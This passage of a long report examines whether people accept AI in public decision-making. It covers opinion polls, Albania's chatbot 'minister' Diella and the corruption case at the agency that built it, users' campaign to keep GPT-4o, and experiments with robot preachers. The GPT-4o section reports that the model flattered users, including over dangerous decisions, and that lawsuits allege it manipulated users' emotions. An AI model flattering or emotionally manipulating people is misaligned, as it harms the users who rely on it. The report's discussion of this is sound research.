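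For routine paperwork, results seem to matter more to people than human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in Britain about systems for processing visas and parking permits. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at once to measure how much each matters. Respondents liked having a human involved, but according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, they cared more about accuracy and cost. They also worried about biased officials, and favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion.

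People are much less flexible about decisions that bind everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are online surveys that each reach about 1,000 people across dozens of countries. In the ninth round, in 2026, the project told participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even so, 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

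These answers and the permit experiment are compatible if people distinguish between applying a rule and making one. People might then accept an accurate system for reading water meters and sending out bills, but not for deciding who may drill a well. Performance legitimacy would require them to accept it in the second role.

One of the most popular explanations in the Global Dialogues was that humans should decide because decisions affect them and not the AI. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed. Genoa took almost the opposite view when it hired an outsider as magistrate, although he could still lose his pay and his next job.

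None of these experiments varied whether a decision went for or against the respondent, so they can't show whether people forgive an AI for ignoring them when they get what they want. Tyler's Chicago interviews could separate the effect of being heard from the effect of the outcome because some respondents had been through real cases.

### Explanations, appeals and human approval

Horvath and colleagues also found that people prefer transparent systems that let them appeal, according to a summary in *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025). This fits the British experiment on warnings, in which opaque or hard-to-contest decisions lowered trust. In a 301-person pilot of that experiment, people who had read that AI decisions were hard to contest became less confident that they could challenge unfair government decisions of any kind. So one badly designed system might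 damage the whole government's reputation, much as Mcloughlin argued about Sri Lanka's university admissions.

Many people want AI to advise human decision-makers, but not to have an equal voice. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) found in three British studies that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, experts or ordinary citizens. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), apparently citing the same research, reports that more than 60 per cent would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight and politicians the rest.

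Pickering and colleagues found a similar preference in surveys of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, more people supported AI that helps members of parliament decide than AI that decides for them. Resistance to AI that decides for them was especially strong in Britain.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a person involved in reading their medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate. It may also matter who that person is. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions in which a human can step in and correct an algorithm. The human's profile affected how able and honest people thought that person was, which in turn affected how fair they found the decision. If this holds more widely, approval by an official whom everyone thinks corrupt would do little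 to make a decision seem fair.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) comes closest to testing how people react when a decision goes against them. An AI interviewer asked people about personal experiences relevant to a policy, and a chart then showed these experiences alongside the predicted support for the policy. In a randomised trial, 181 people all faced decisions they had said they didn't want. Those who explored the chart saw the decision as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

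This resembles Tyler's finding about fair procedure, but here people learned why others disagreed rather than receiving fair treatment themselves. The trial was small, and the losers gave up nothing. The AI collected and presented opinions but didn't make the decision, so the result doesn't show that people would accept losing when an AI decides.

### Polls that compare AI with politicians

The most quoted figure in this field comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which states that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Participants don't seem to have compared the two directly. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, from Tech and Social Cohesion, explains that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. If everyone who trusted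 officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30 per cent trusted their chatbot but not officials.

The gap is still striking, but people had probably chosen their chatbot and could close it whenever they liked, while their representatives can tax them. Trusting a chatbot also doesn't mean accepting that it has a right to govern.

In the same surveys, only about 37 or 38 per cent of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the public as consistently saying that it could. The ninth round also asked how people would most like their community to make decisions. About half wanted to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, while 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding for them and only 3.7 per cent chose an AI doing so. Evidently,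 many of those who think an AI could make better decisions don't want it to make them.

The table shows these figures alongside those from other polls. The European figures come from a poll that Starke and Lünich cite, and the German figure comes from a survey that Lünich and colleagues cite. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports on a survey of 1,501 American adults, and YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens.

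| Where and when | Question, in outline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2019 | Are you in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running your country? | 25% (Netherlands 43%, Portugal 19%) | Starke and Lünich |
| Germany, 2023 | Do you favour using AI in political decisions? | about 15% | Lünich and colleagues |
| 68 countries, online, 2025 | Do you trust your chatbot, or elected officials, to act in your best interests? | 58% and 28% | Tech and Social Cohesion |
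| 69 countries, online, 2026 | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your representatives? | 36.6% | Collective Intelligence Project |
| United States, November 2025 | Do you trust AI searches, or the US government, to give reliable information? | 37% and 31% | GovTech |
| United States, spring 2026 | How much do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov |
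| United States, spring 2026 | How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount | YouGov |

In polls, people rate AI as more helpful and better informed than politicians, but only a minority say it should make the decisions. The size of that minority depends heavily on how the question is worded, so the 2019 and 2023 figures can't be used to show a trend.

Only the Global Dialogues repeated the same question often enough to show change. Agreement that AI could make better decisions than representatives rose slightly between March and August 2025 but was no higher in 2026. Yet Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68 per cent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45 per cent in late 2024. Only 34 per cent would let it even assist with hiring decisions, and 26 per cent with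 parole. There is no sign yet that people who get used to an AI's help also come to accept its authority.

The polls disagree about whether AI appeals to people who have given up on their government. The Global Dialogues suggest that chatbots are filling a gap left by politicians, but Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more willing to accept AI in parliament. The results probably differ because Pickering and colleagues asked about AI controlled by the state. If so, people who distrust a failing state would also distrust any AI it introduced, but might not distrust an AI from elsewhere.

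An AI from elsewhere would probably belong to a company, which would create a different problem. In the Global Dialogues, 55 per cent of people trusted chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Support in the permit experiment also fell when private firms were involved.

### What hypothetical questions leave out

All the experiments described here took place in Britain or Germany, or among volunteers with no real stake in the decision. None was carried out in a country affected by conflict, and no comparable study appears to have been.

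The Global Dialogues reach further but don't help much. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls its sample "representative", but the report on the ninth round says it isn't a nationally representative poll. Participants need reliable internet access, most live in cities, and 67 per cent are under 35. The ninth round had 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of about 16 per country, which is far too few to draw conclusions about Somalia or South Sudan even if people there took part.

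Two larger surveys included poorer and less stable places, but neither shows whether people would accept an AI that governed them. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) describes a Pew survey of more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, including Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and in the West Bank. The questions it reports were about jobs and whether people trusted China, the United States or the EU to regulate AI. In an earlier survey, people in 142 countries were asked whether machines that can make decisions would mostly help or harm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that answers varied greatly by region, and that business and government executives were more enthusiastic than factory and service workers.

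A second weakness is that these studies measure opinion. Nobody paid a tax that an AI had set or gave up land because an AI had ruled against him. Voting is at least an action, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* mentions a 2022 election in which a candidate called AI Mayor received only 516 votes. But fringe candidates of every kind do badly, so the result is little evidence about AI in particular. The surveys in Kandahar at least asked about risky actions, and players in the Liberian tax game could lose real money. Researchers could run the same tax game with an AI setting the rate and choosing whom to audit.

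The alternative to AI in these experiments was also always a working government. A German who learns that an algorithm will set the budget sees it take over a decision from a parliament he helped elect. A villager whose district has no functioning council might instead compare the AI with a gang, a warlord or nobody at all, so he might accept it more readily than people in Germany or Britain do. But he would also have fewer ways to correct it, and in the British experiment the thought of a decision that nobody could properly contest was enough to cancel out the benefits.

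## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system a seat in its cabinet, at least in name. The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that the system, called Diella ("sun" in Albanian), would decide all public tenders and end corruption in them. Participants in the survey experiments only had to imagine a machine with such power. But a year later Diella still appears to be a chatbot, and there is no public evidence that any company has won or lost a contract because of it. The case shows how a government tries to make an AI acceptable, but not whether people would accept its rulings, because nobody has yet had to. Rama claimed performance, procedural and identity legitimacy for Diella. Three months after its appointment, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that built it of rigging tenders.

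### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for documents and other state services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Union's security research institute, EUISS (2025), considers this likely but notes that no official document confirms it. AKSHI also runs much of the state's other computing and reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung.

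Rama announced the promotion on 11 September 2025, while presenting his new cabinet to his party. Dawn reported that Diella would take all decisions on tenders, which would become "100-percent corruption-free". Ministries were to hand over these decisions in phases, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*.

A week later, Rama used part of his speaking time in parliament to show a video of a woman in traditional Albanian costume, who told members in a calm synthetic voice, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." Opposition members, who disputed the result of that year's election, shouted and banged on their desks. The speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

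Diella was better received abroad, and in February 2026 it won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, from more than 1,500 entries. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot at the time. A month earlier, *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* (Jakes) had reported that it would soon summarise companies' bids to help assess which bidder was best qualified. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

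The system that eventually handles tenders may not be Diella. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania, Brojka (2026) understands from her enquiries that AKSHI will buy a different one. She describes Rama's announcement as political communication bordering on public relations.

In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). These aims are more modest than abolishing corruption in tenders, and making services more accessible is closer to what the chatbot does.

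### Who is legally responsible

Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* adds that ministers must be citizens, over 18 and mentally competent. Gazmend Bardhi, who led the opposition Democrats in parliament, called Diella's status unconstitutional and the appointment "buffoonery".

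In the video, the avatar replied that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", according to Semini's *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025). But the objection is mainly about accountability rather than biology. In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj said that a minister has to be accountable to citizens, which an algorithm can't be.

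The president's decree appointing the cabinet left Diella off the list of ministers and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". So Diella is not legally a minister, and Rama answers for whatever it does.

The decree is less helpful to a company that thinks it lost a contract because of an AI. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in four tasks: drafting the documents that invite bids, supporting electronic auctions and purchasing, freezing or unfreezing a tender after a complaint, and monitoring contracts. None of these clearly includes choosing the winner. Brojka found that the changes also don't specify how anyone would monitor the system or which institution would be liable for its mistakes. The government published a draft AI strategy in August 2025 but had not adopted it by May 2026.

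EUISS reports that the government has repeatedly promised human supervision, with elected officials formally making the decisions. This is sensible, and it fits the survey experiments, in which people accepted AI more readily when humans had the last word. It also undermines the original promise, because a company can still bribe the official who makes the final decision. Bribing officials for that decision would be pointless if nobody checked the machine, but then no human would really have made it, and Rama has promised both human control and protection from bribery.

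EUISS also points out that even a system that only advises has to choose which facts to put first and which to leave out. An official who reads a one-page summary of five bids may sign the decision without noticing how much those choices have already determined it.

### Results that nobody has measured

Diella's most plausible achievement so far is in public services rather than tenders. Jakes writes that it helps people apply for services online, replacing a system in which they paid bribes for documents and appointments. This would matter to many people, since EUISS reports that one in four users of public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous 12 months.

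Most of the credit probably belongs to the website, however. E-Albania offered about 95 per cent of state services before it had a chatbot, and people who apply online avoid a clerk who could demand a bribe, whether or not an avatar explains the form. The chatbot may help people who find the forms confusing, since 88 per cent of Albanians are online but only 32 per cent have basic digital skills.

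Rama's main claim was about tenders. According to Jakes's article, nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because it is meant to prevent corruption rather than detect it. This is unconvincing, because researchers routinely measure prevention. If ministries did hand over their tenders in phases, researchers could compare the ministries that had switched with those still waiting, much as the Afghan village trial did with wells and councils. They could measure how many companies bid, how often the same ones won and how far the final cost exceeded the bid.

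The main obstacle is that Diella seems to have made no decisions to study, which also makes one favourable assessment hard to accept. According to Jakes, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement more efficient and impartial. But two months later, the technology specialist Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

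Albania fell from 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index for 2024 to 91st of 182 in the 2025 edition. The fall also provides almost no evidence about Diella, because the index measures perceptions and Diella had its title for less than four months of 2025.

### "She has no cousins"

Rama argues that Diella is impartial because it has nobody to favour. "She has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania," he said, according to Channels TV. Diella also needs no pay and has no personal interests. In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, he applied the point to the whole country. An Albanian news site's copy of Jakes's article quotes him describing a place where "we are all related", while Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption* gives the phrase as "a country of cousins".

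The argument has some merit. Unlike an official whose cousin owns a building firm, a computer program has no reason to overrate that firm's bid. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could reduce the scope for outside influence on the evaluation. It could also replace vague judgements, such as whether a company's experience is "sufficient", with numerical scores.

But a system can be biased without having any interests of its own. Suppose AKSHI trains one on ten years of Albanian tenders, some of which officials secretly rigged. Because the data doesn't show which ones were rigged, the system gives high scores to companies that resemble the usual winners. It could go on favouring an official's relatives for years after he retired. Brojka warns that such a system would reproduce the corruption and help to legitimise it.

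Rama has also said that Diella "doesn't care if she gets fired", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama*. He meant it as praise, since nobody can pressure Diella by threatening its job. But Genoa's podestà behaved well partly because he cared about his pay and his next post. Any penalty for Diella's bad decisions has to fall on the people who run it. Whether it does depends on Albania's courts, parliament and voters, the same people Rama wants to protect from the influence of cousins.

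The government's other procedural claim is that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But according to DW, by October 2025 it had given no details of the training data, code or human supervision. By May 2026, AKSHI had not answered Brojka's questions.

An audit needs that kind of information. Brojka mentions cases in the Netherlands and other EU countries where officials used AI to decide who was eligible for social aid, and the systems turned out to discriminate. The institutions could trace how the AI had reached its answers, explain this to the people affected and stop using the systems. A losing bidder in Albania would need the same information to find out whether a low score reflected a poor bid or a bad system.

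### A borrowed costume and a borrowed face

The government also gave Diella a national identity. The avatar wears folk dress, has an Albanian name and has appeared in a video with the Albanian and EU flags behind it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees this as an attempt to combine heritage with technological ambition, aimed at Albanians at home, the large diaspora and foreign partners. It writes, without citing a survey, that many Albanians abroad felt proud, while those at home, especially in rural areas with poor internet access, found the project remote from their lives.

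The costume doesn't fit well with the rest of Rama's case. He recommends Diella because it has no ties to anyone in Albania, and people are asked in the speech to ignore its origin, but the folk dress presents it as a fellow Albanian. In Sulawesi the subjects themselves spoke of foreign rulers as family, whereas in Albania the government chose the costume, and there is no evidence that people have come to see Diella as one of them.

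The avatar's face belongs to Anila Bisha, who has been an actor for almost 40 years. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed her image and voice to be used for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. She was watching the cabinet presentation with her family when she saw her likeness introduced as a minister. She has sued Rama, the cabinet, AKSHI and the private company that helped make the avatar, and is seeking €1 million in damages. She also asked the court to suspend the use of her face and voice until it rules.

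The government replied that Bisha's claim has no basis. Elton Peppo, a law lecturer in Tirana, told Shehu that the central issue is personal data, which under Albanian law includes a person's face and voice and can't be used beyond the agreed purpose. The outcome may depend on whether a chatbot that answers questions about paperwork and a "minister" who addresses parliament are the same product. The government used a real person's face to make a machine familiar, and this also exposed it to a claim from her. For months strangers addressed Bisha as "Minister Diella", and she worried about what the avatar would say in her voice.

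Critics think the display was meant to distract attention. Artan Fuga, a communications professor and member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention". In his view, the opposition wanted to argue about the election and the government's programme but ended up arguing about an avatar. A commentator for European Western Balkans (2025) saw Diella as an extension of Rama's personal style of rule, noting that Rama had named his cabinet without consulting even its ministers.

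These critics can't prove what Rama intended. He also had a reason to want attention abroad, because Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030 and corruption is one of the main obstacles. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the region at King's College London, told Jakes that Diella was Rama's way of showing the EU that he understood its concern. But the publicity did come easily. Rama later joked that Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning digital assistants for members of parliament. Nikolic's *Democracy Meets AI* describes how the joke turned an institutional reform into viral theatre.

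### The case against AKSHI's managers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) made public an investigation of AKSHI. A court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews describes the case as of mid-August 2026, relying on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have also charged two owners of technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in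 2025, and that his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

In mid-August prosecutors were still investigating these allegations and had not indicted any of the accused. Later that month Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported the arrest of a businessman, Ergys Agasi. According to Wikiwand's *AKSHI public procurement scandal*, he is one of two men whose companies allegedly benefited from the rigged tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that AKSHI was still under investigation on Diella's first anniversary in September.

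Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case gives no reason to think that anyone built the chatbot corruptly or tampered with its answers. The case does more damage to the plan to use AI to prevent tender rigging, because AKSHI will hold a tender for that AI system if Brojka is right about what comes next.

### An impartial machine run by partial people

The alleged methods also show how little an honest evaluator can do if other people control what reaches it. In an invented example, three companies bid to build a state database, and an AI system awards up to 60 points for price and up to 40 for quality. A company's price points are 60 × the lowest bid ÷ its own bid.

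| Company | Bid | Quality points | Score against both rivals | Score as only bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | €10 million | 25 | 73 | 85 |
| First rival | €8 million | 35 | 95 | – |
| Second rival | €9 million | 30 | 83 | – |

If all three bid, the first rival wins easily. But suppose an official adds a requirement that only the well-connected company meets, which disqualifies the first rival, and someone threatens the second until it withdraws. The well-connected company then wins, and its score rises from 73 to 85 because its bid is now the lowest. The state pays €2 million more than it needed to. The machine scored every bid it received impartially, and an auditor who checks its arithmetic will find no mistake.

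People with a stake in a tender can also intervene at other points. They can choose the training data, set the weights for price and quality, decide whether to act on the result, and replace the system if it gives inconvenient answers. Because an AI has no relatives, using it to compare bids removes one opportunity for favouritism. This may be worth having, but it falls far short of making tenders free of corruption.

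AI might do more good by looking for suspicious patterns than by choosing who wins public contracts. Brazil's comptroller uses a system called Alice to detect fraud in tenders, and researchers in Spain have built an early-warning system for potentially corrupt ones. A program that compares thousands of tenders could reveal that one company is repeatedly the only bidder. Such a program helps most if people outside the government can use it too. Brojka infers that Albania's changes to the law are meant to make officials' work easier rather than to increase public scrutiny.

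Diella's standing also depends on its operators, while a human official can earn respect independently. A Taliban judge had his own standing as a religious scholar, so litigants could respect him while disliking the movement. Diella has no reputation independent of AKSHI's or Rama's. AKSHI and Rama decide what it does and who writes its speeches, and if it really runs on American models, foreign companies have some control over it too. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that allegations against the agency inevitably damage the credibility of the system it manages.

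The operators' own standing is poor. EUISS reports that 75 per cent of Albanians distrust political parties and 60 per cent distrust parliament, and fears that an AI minister could reduce trust further. It cites no poll on Diella itself. DW reported that in the summer of 2026 thousands of people protested daily for over a month to demand Rama's resignation, accusing his government of cronyism and corruption. These protests were against Rama, so they are not evidence of how people see Diella. The Week's *Albania’s AI government minister* quotes Facebook users who expected the worst of both Rama and Diella, including one who wrote that "stealing will continue and Diella will be blamed".

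Albania has an anti-corruption body that people have come to trust, according to a Transparency International report that GovInsider describes. It consists of SPAK and the special courts, which gained that trust by convicting former politicians. SPAK's prosecutors presumably have as many family ties as other Albanians, but they have pursued a former president, the mayor of Tirana, a deputy prime minister close to Rama and the managers of the agency that made Diella.

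## Chatbot users and robot preachers: whether a machine can share an identity

Albania's government dressed its AI minister in folk costume, but there is no sign that Albanians came to see it as one of their own. The closest case to loyalty to a machine is that of some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, who became attached to it without such cultural symbols. They gave it names such as Rui and Hugh, called it a friend or a partner, and protested in public when the company withdrew the model behind it.

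### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and ChatGPT ran on it by default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT's menu. It gave users no notice (Willison, 2025). So many complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said the company would monitor the model's use before deciding when to retire it.

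On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had responded to the complaints by adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 0.1 per cent at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may understate demand because, according to one petition, ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all.

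The protesters organised on Reddit and planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and others built their own versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, its paid interface for programmers. Campaigners wrote a report, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, for the justice departments of California and Delaware.

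The table shows the size of the campaign, using figures from GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

| Action | Size |
|---|---|
| Petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, begun in April 2025 | 21,900 signatures in February 2026, 23,930 by October |
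| Petition to release the model for research, begun in February 2026 | 472 signatures by October |
| Original posts on X tagged #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 61,846 from 6,270 accounts |
| Vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, 28 February 2026 | just over 30 people |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled. The company did not change its mind a second time, and the campaign has since reduced its demands. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied as of October. Programmers will also lose access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

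### What the users were attached to

People could have been attached to the model itself, to its manner, or to what they had built up with it over months of conversation. Wu sorted the #keep4o posts by the reasons people gave in them. About 23,000 posts included at least one reason, and each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
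|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public interest or ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% |

Shared history comes last, which is surprising if people were mourning a companion who knew them. But 63 per cent of the posts that mentioned it also mentioned trust or a relationship, so the categories are hard to separate. Wu labelled the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. The only check so far used 200 posts labelled by one human and five AI models. Among the main categories, the human agreed with the models least about shared history.

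Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, worked on a smaller scale but had two people read every post. The 1,482 English posts came from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user, for whom the companion and the model were the same thing, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

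Other users disagreed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes many who saw their companion as separate from the model and the model as only the medium it spoke through. When the companion began to sound wrong, they accused the company of harming it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, quotes one user who said that they and their companion "never lost each other in the shift from 4o to 5" and who advised others on how to do the same. The Guardian reported that users could recreate a companion's memories and quirks on a rival such as Anthropic's Claude, but that those it spoke to thought nothing compared with GPT-4o.

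It isn't clear what the newer models lacked. Users called them cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, rejects that explanation in its title. Perhaps users missed familiar phrasing, or a tendency to play along that OpenAI had deliberately reduced. The company had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it praised users for almost anything, including plainly dangerous decisions. Several families have sued OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. The warmth that made people defend the model may therefore have been bad for some of them.

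### Whether this was loyalty

GPT-4o's defenders meet part of the test for loyalty. They spent months campaigning for the old model even though their subscription included newer and more capable ones. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining service, leaving and complaining, and thought loyalty makes people complain when they would otherwise leave. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few stories of people moving to another provider.

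They also blamed others for the model's failures. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it was diverting sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Users accused the company of passing off a substitute as GPT-4o. In the invented example of a clinic run by a liberation movement, villagers likewise blamed the government in the capital for the missing medicine.

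But many of these people thought GPT-4o was better. If so, no rival was offering them more, and they were asking for a product they preferred, as people do when a company ruins their favourite software. Complaint, in Hirschman's sense, can also come from people who have nowhere else to go. Lai suggests that this happened here, because someone who believes Rui exists only on OpenAI's computers can't take him elsewhere. A better test of loyalty would be to let GPT-4o get steadily worse and see who stayed.

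It is also unknown how many people a better rival won over. Most users moved to newer models, but largely because OpenAI moved them, and anyone who came to like GPT-5 would have stopped posting under #keep4o. Finding out would have required a panel survey that began before August 2025. People do seem able to become attached to other models. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users are now mourning GPT-5.6 and complaining that its replacement is inferior, though it is unknown whether any of them once mourned GPT-4o.

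OpenAI gained little from users' affection for GPT-4o. Of the posts that contained a demand, 46 per cent called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent called for GPT-4o's return or opposed its removal. The campaign accused OpenAI in a press release of a "calculated breach of trust". People can evidently love a machine and distrust whoever runs it. This matters a great deal for an AI provider, because the operator sets the rules and the fees.

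Much of the anger was about procedure. In Lai's sample, 28 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice also mentioned rights, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was about half. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Wanting to pick is close to the opposite of accepting an authority, since a citizen can't switch tax offices when he dislikes his own. Nobody ever received an order from GPT-4o to pay a tax or give up a field, so its users' attachment doesn't show whether they would have obeyed it.

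Still, a small share of ChatGPT's users got OpenAI to keep a model running for six months longer than it had planned. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators need to act before such attachments spread, because afterwards users will resist any change. That may overstate the users' power, since their second campaign failed. But OpenAI only had to ignore a small minority of its customers, and a government whose whole population had grown fond of an AI might find it much harder to switch that AI off.

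### Robot preachers and costly commitment

ChatGPT's users chose their companions' identities, whereas *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) studied machines with ready-made ones. At a temple in Japan, 398 people heard a sermon from either a human Buddhist priest or Mindar, a robot built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy. The rulers of Sulawesi gained from stories that their ancestors came from heaven, but Mindar's divine appearance didn't make up for its being a machine. People found it less credible than the priest and donated less, as *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* reports.

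A study at a temple in Singapore used Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to Cosmos, the researchers gave 239 visitors five Singapore dollars each, which they could keep or donate. Again, those who had seen the robot gave less, and they found it slightly less credible. In the United States, 274 Christians read a sermon online. Jackson had written it himself, but some participants were told that a human preacher wrote it and others that an AI did. Those told it was by an AI rated it less credible. Because the words were identical, only the supposed author can explain the difference, as with the EU budget in the German experiment.

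The gap in credibility was modest. The robots scored 3.12 and the human preachers 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Mind Matters (2023). Jackson accepts that many people think robots could preach effectively, though more are unconvinced. The donations are more informative than the ratings because people gave up money they could have kept, although the researchers had given them that money a few minutes earlier.

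Jackson's explanation is that robots can't show commitment through sacrifice. A listener can't tell from a sermon praising poverty whether the preacher believes it. But if he has lived on very little for 30 years, he is probably sincere, since someone without faith would have found an easier living. A robot has no money, comfort or free time to give up. A programmer could make it go without electricity on fast days, but this wouldn't be evidence of what it believed, and PsyPost notes that people see robots as unable to believe anything.

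This is plausible and would apply to causes other than religion. The nurse in the liberation movement's clinic had lost her brothers in the war, which is a better reason to trust her commitment than anything she might say. An AI's operator could make sacrifices on its behalf, such as charging nothing in a year of drought, but people would learn only about the operator's commitment, not the machine's.

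The experiments don't prove this explanation, however. The robots differed from the priests in many ways besides sacrifice, including their voices and their novelty, and nobody varied how much a preacher had given up. Researchers could test the explanation by telling some listeners that a human priest had grown rich from his temple and others that he had given everything away. If sacrifice is what makes a preacher credible, listeners should find the robot about as credible as the rich priest. Nordot also points out that Jackson and colleagues didn't look for conditions in which robots would be more credible.

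The studies also appeared only months after ChatGPT's release, and worshippers who now talk to a chatbot every day might react differently. Later experiments with language models have mostly measured whether a chatbot can change people's minds, and seldom whether people will give it money or follow it.

### A machine with a team, a country or a party

Putting people on a team with a robot can be enough to make them side with it. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on human-robot interaction, summarises earlier experiments in which participants favoured the robots on their own team. In one, they chose to give unpleasant blasts of noise to humans on the other team to spare their own robots. The participants were in another room and suffered none of the harm themselves, but the experiment does show that a person can treat a machine as an insider and a human being as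 an outsider.

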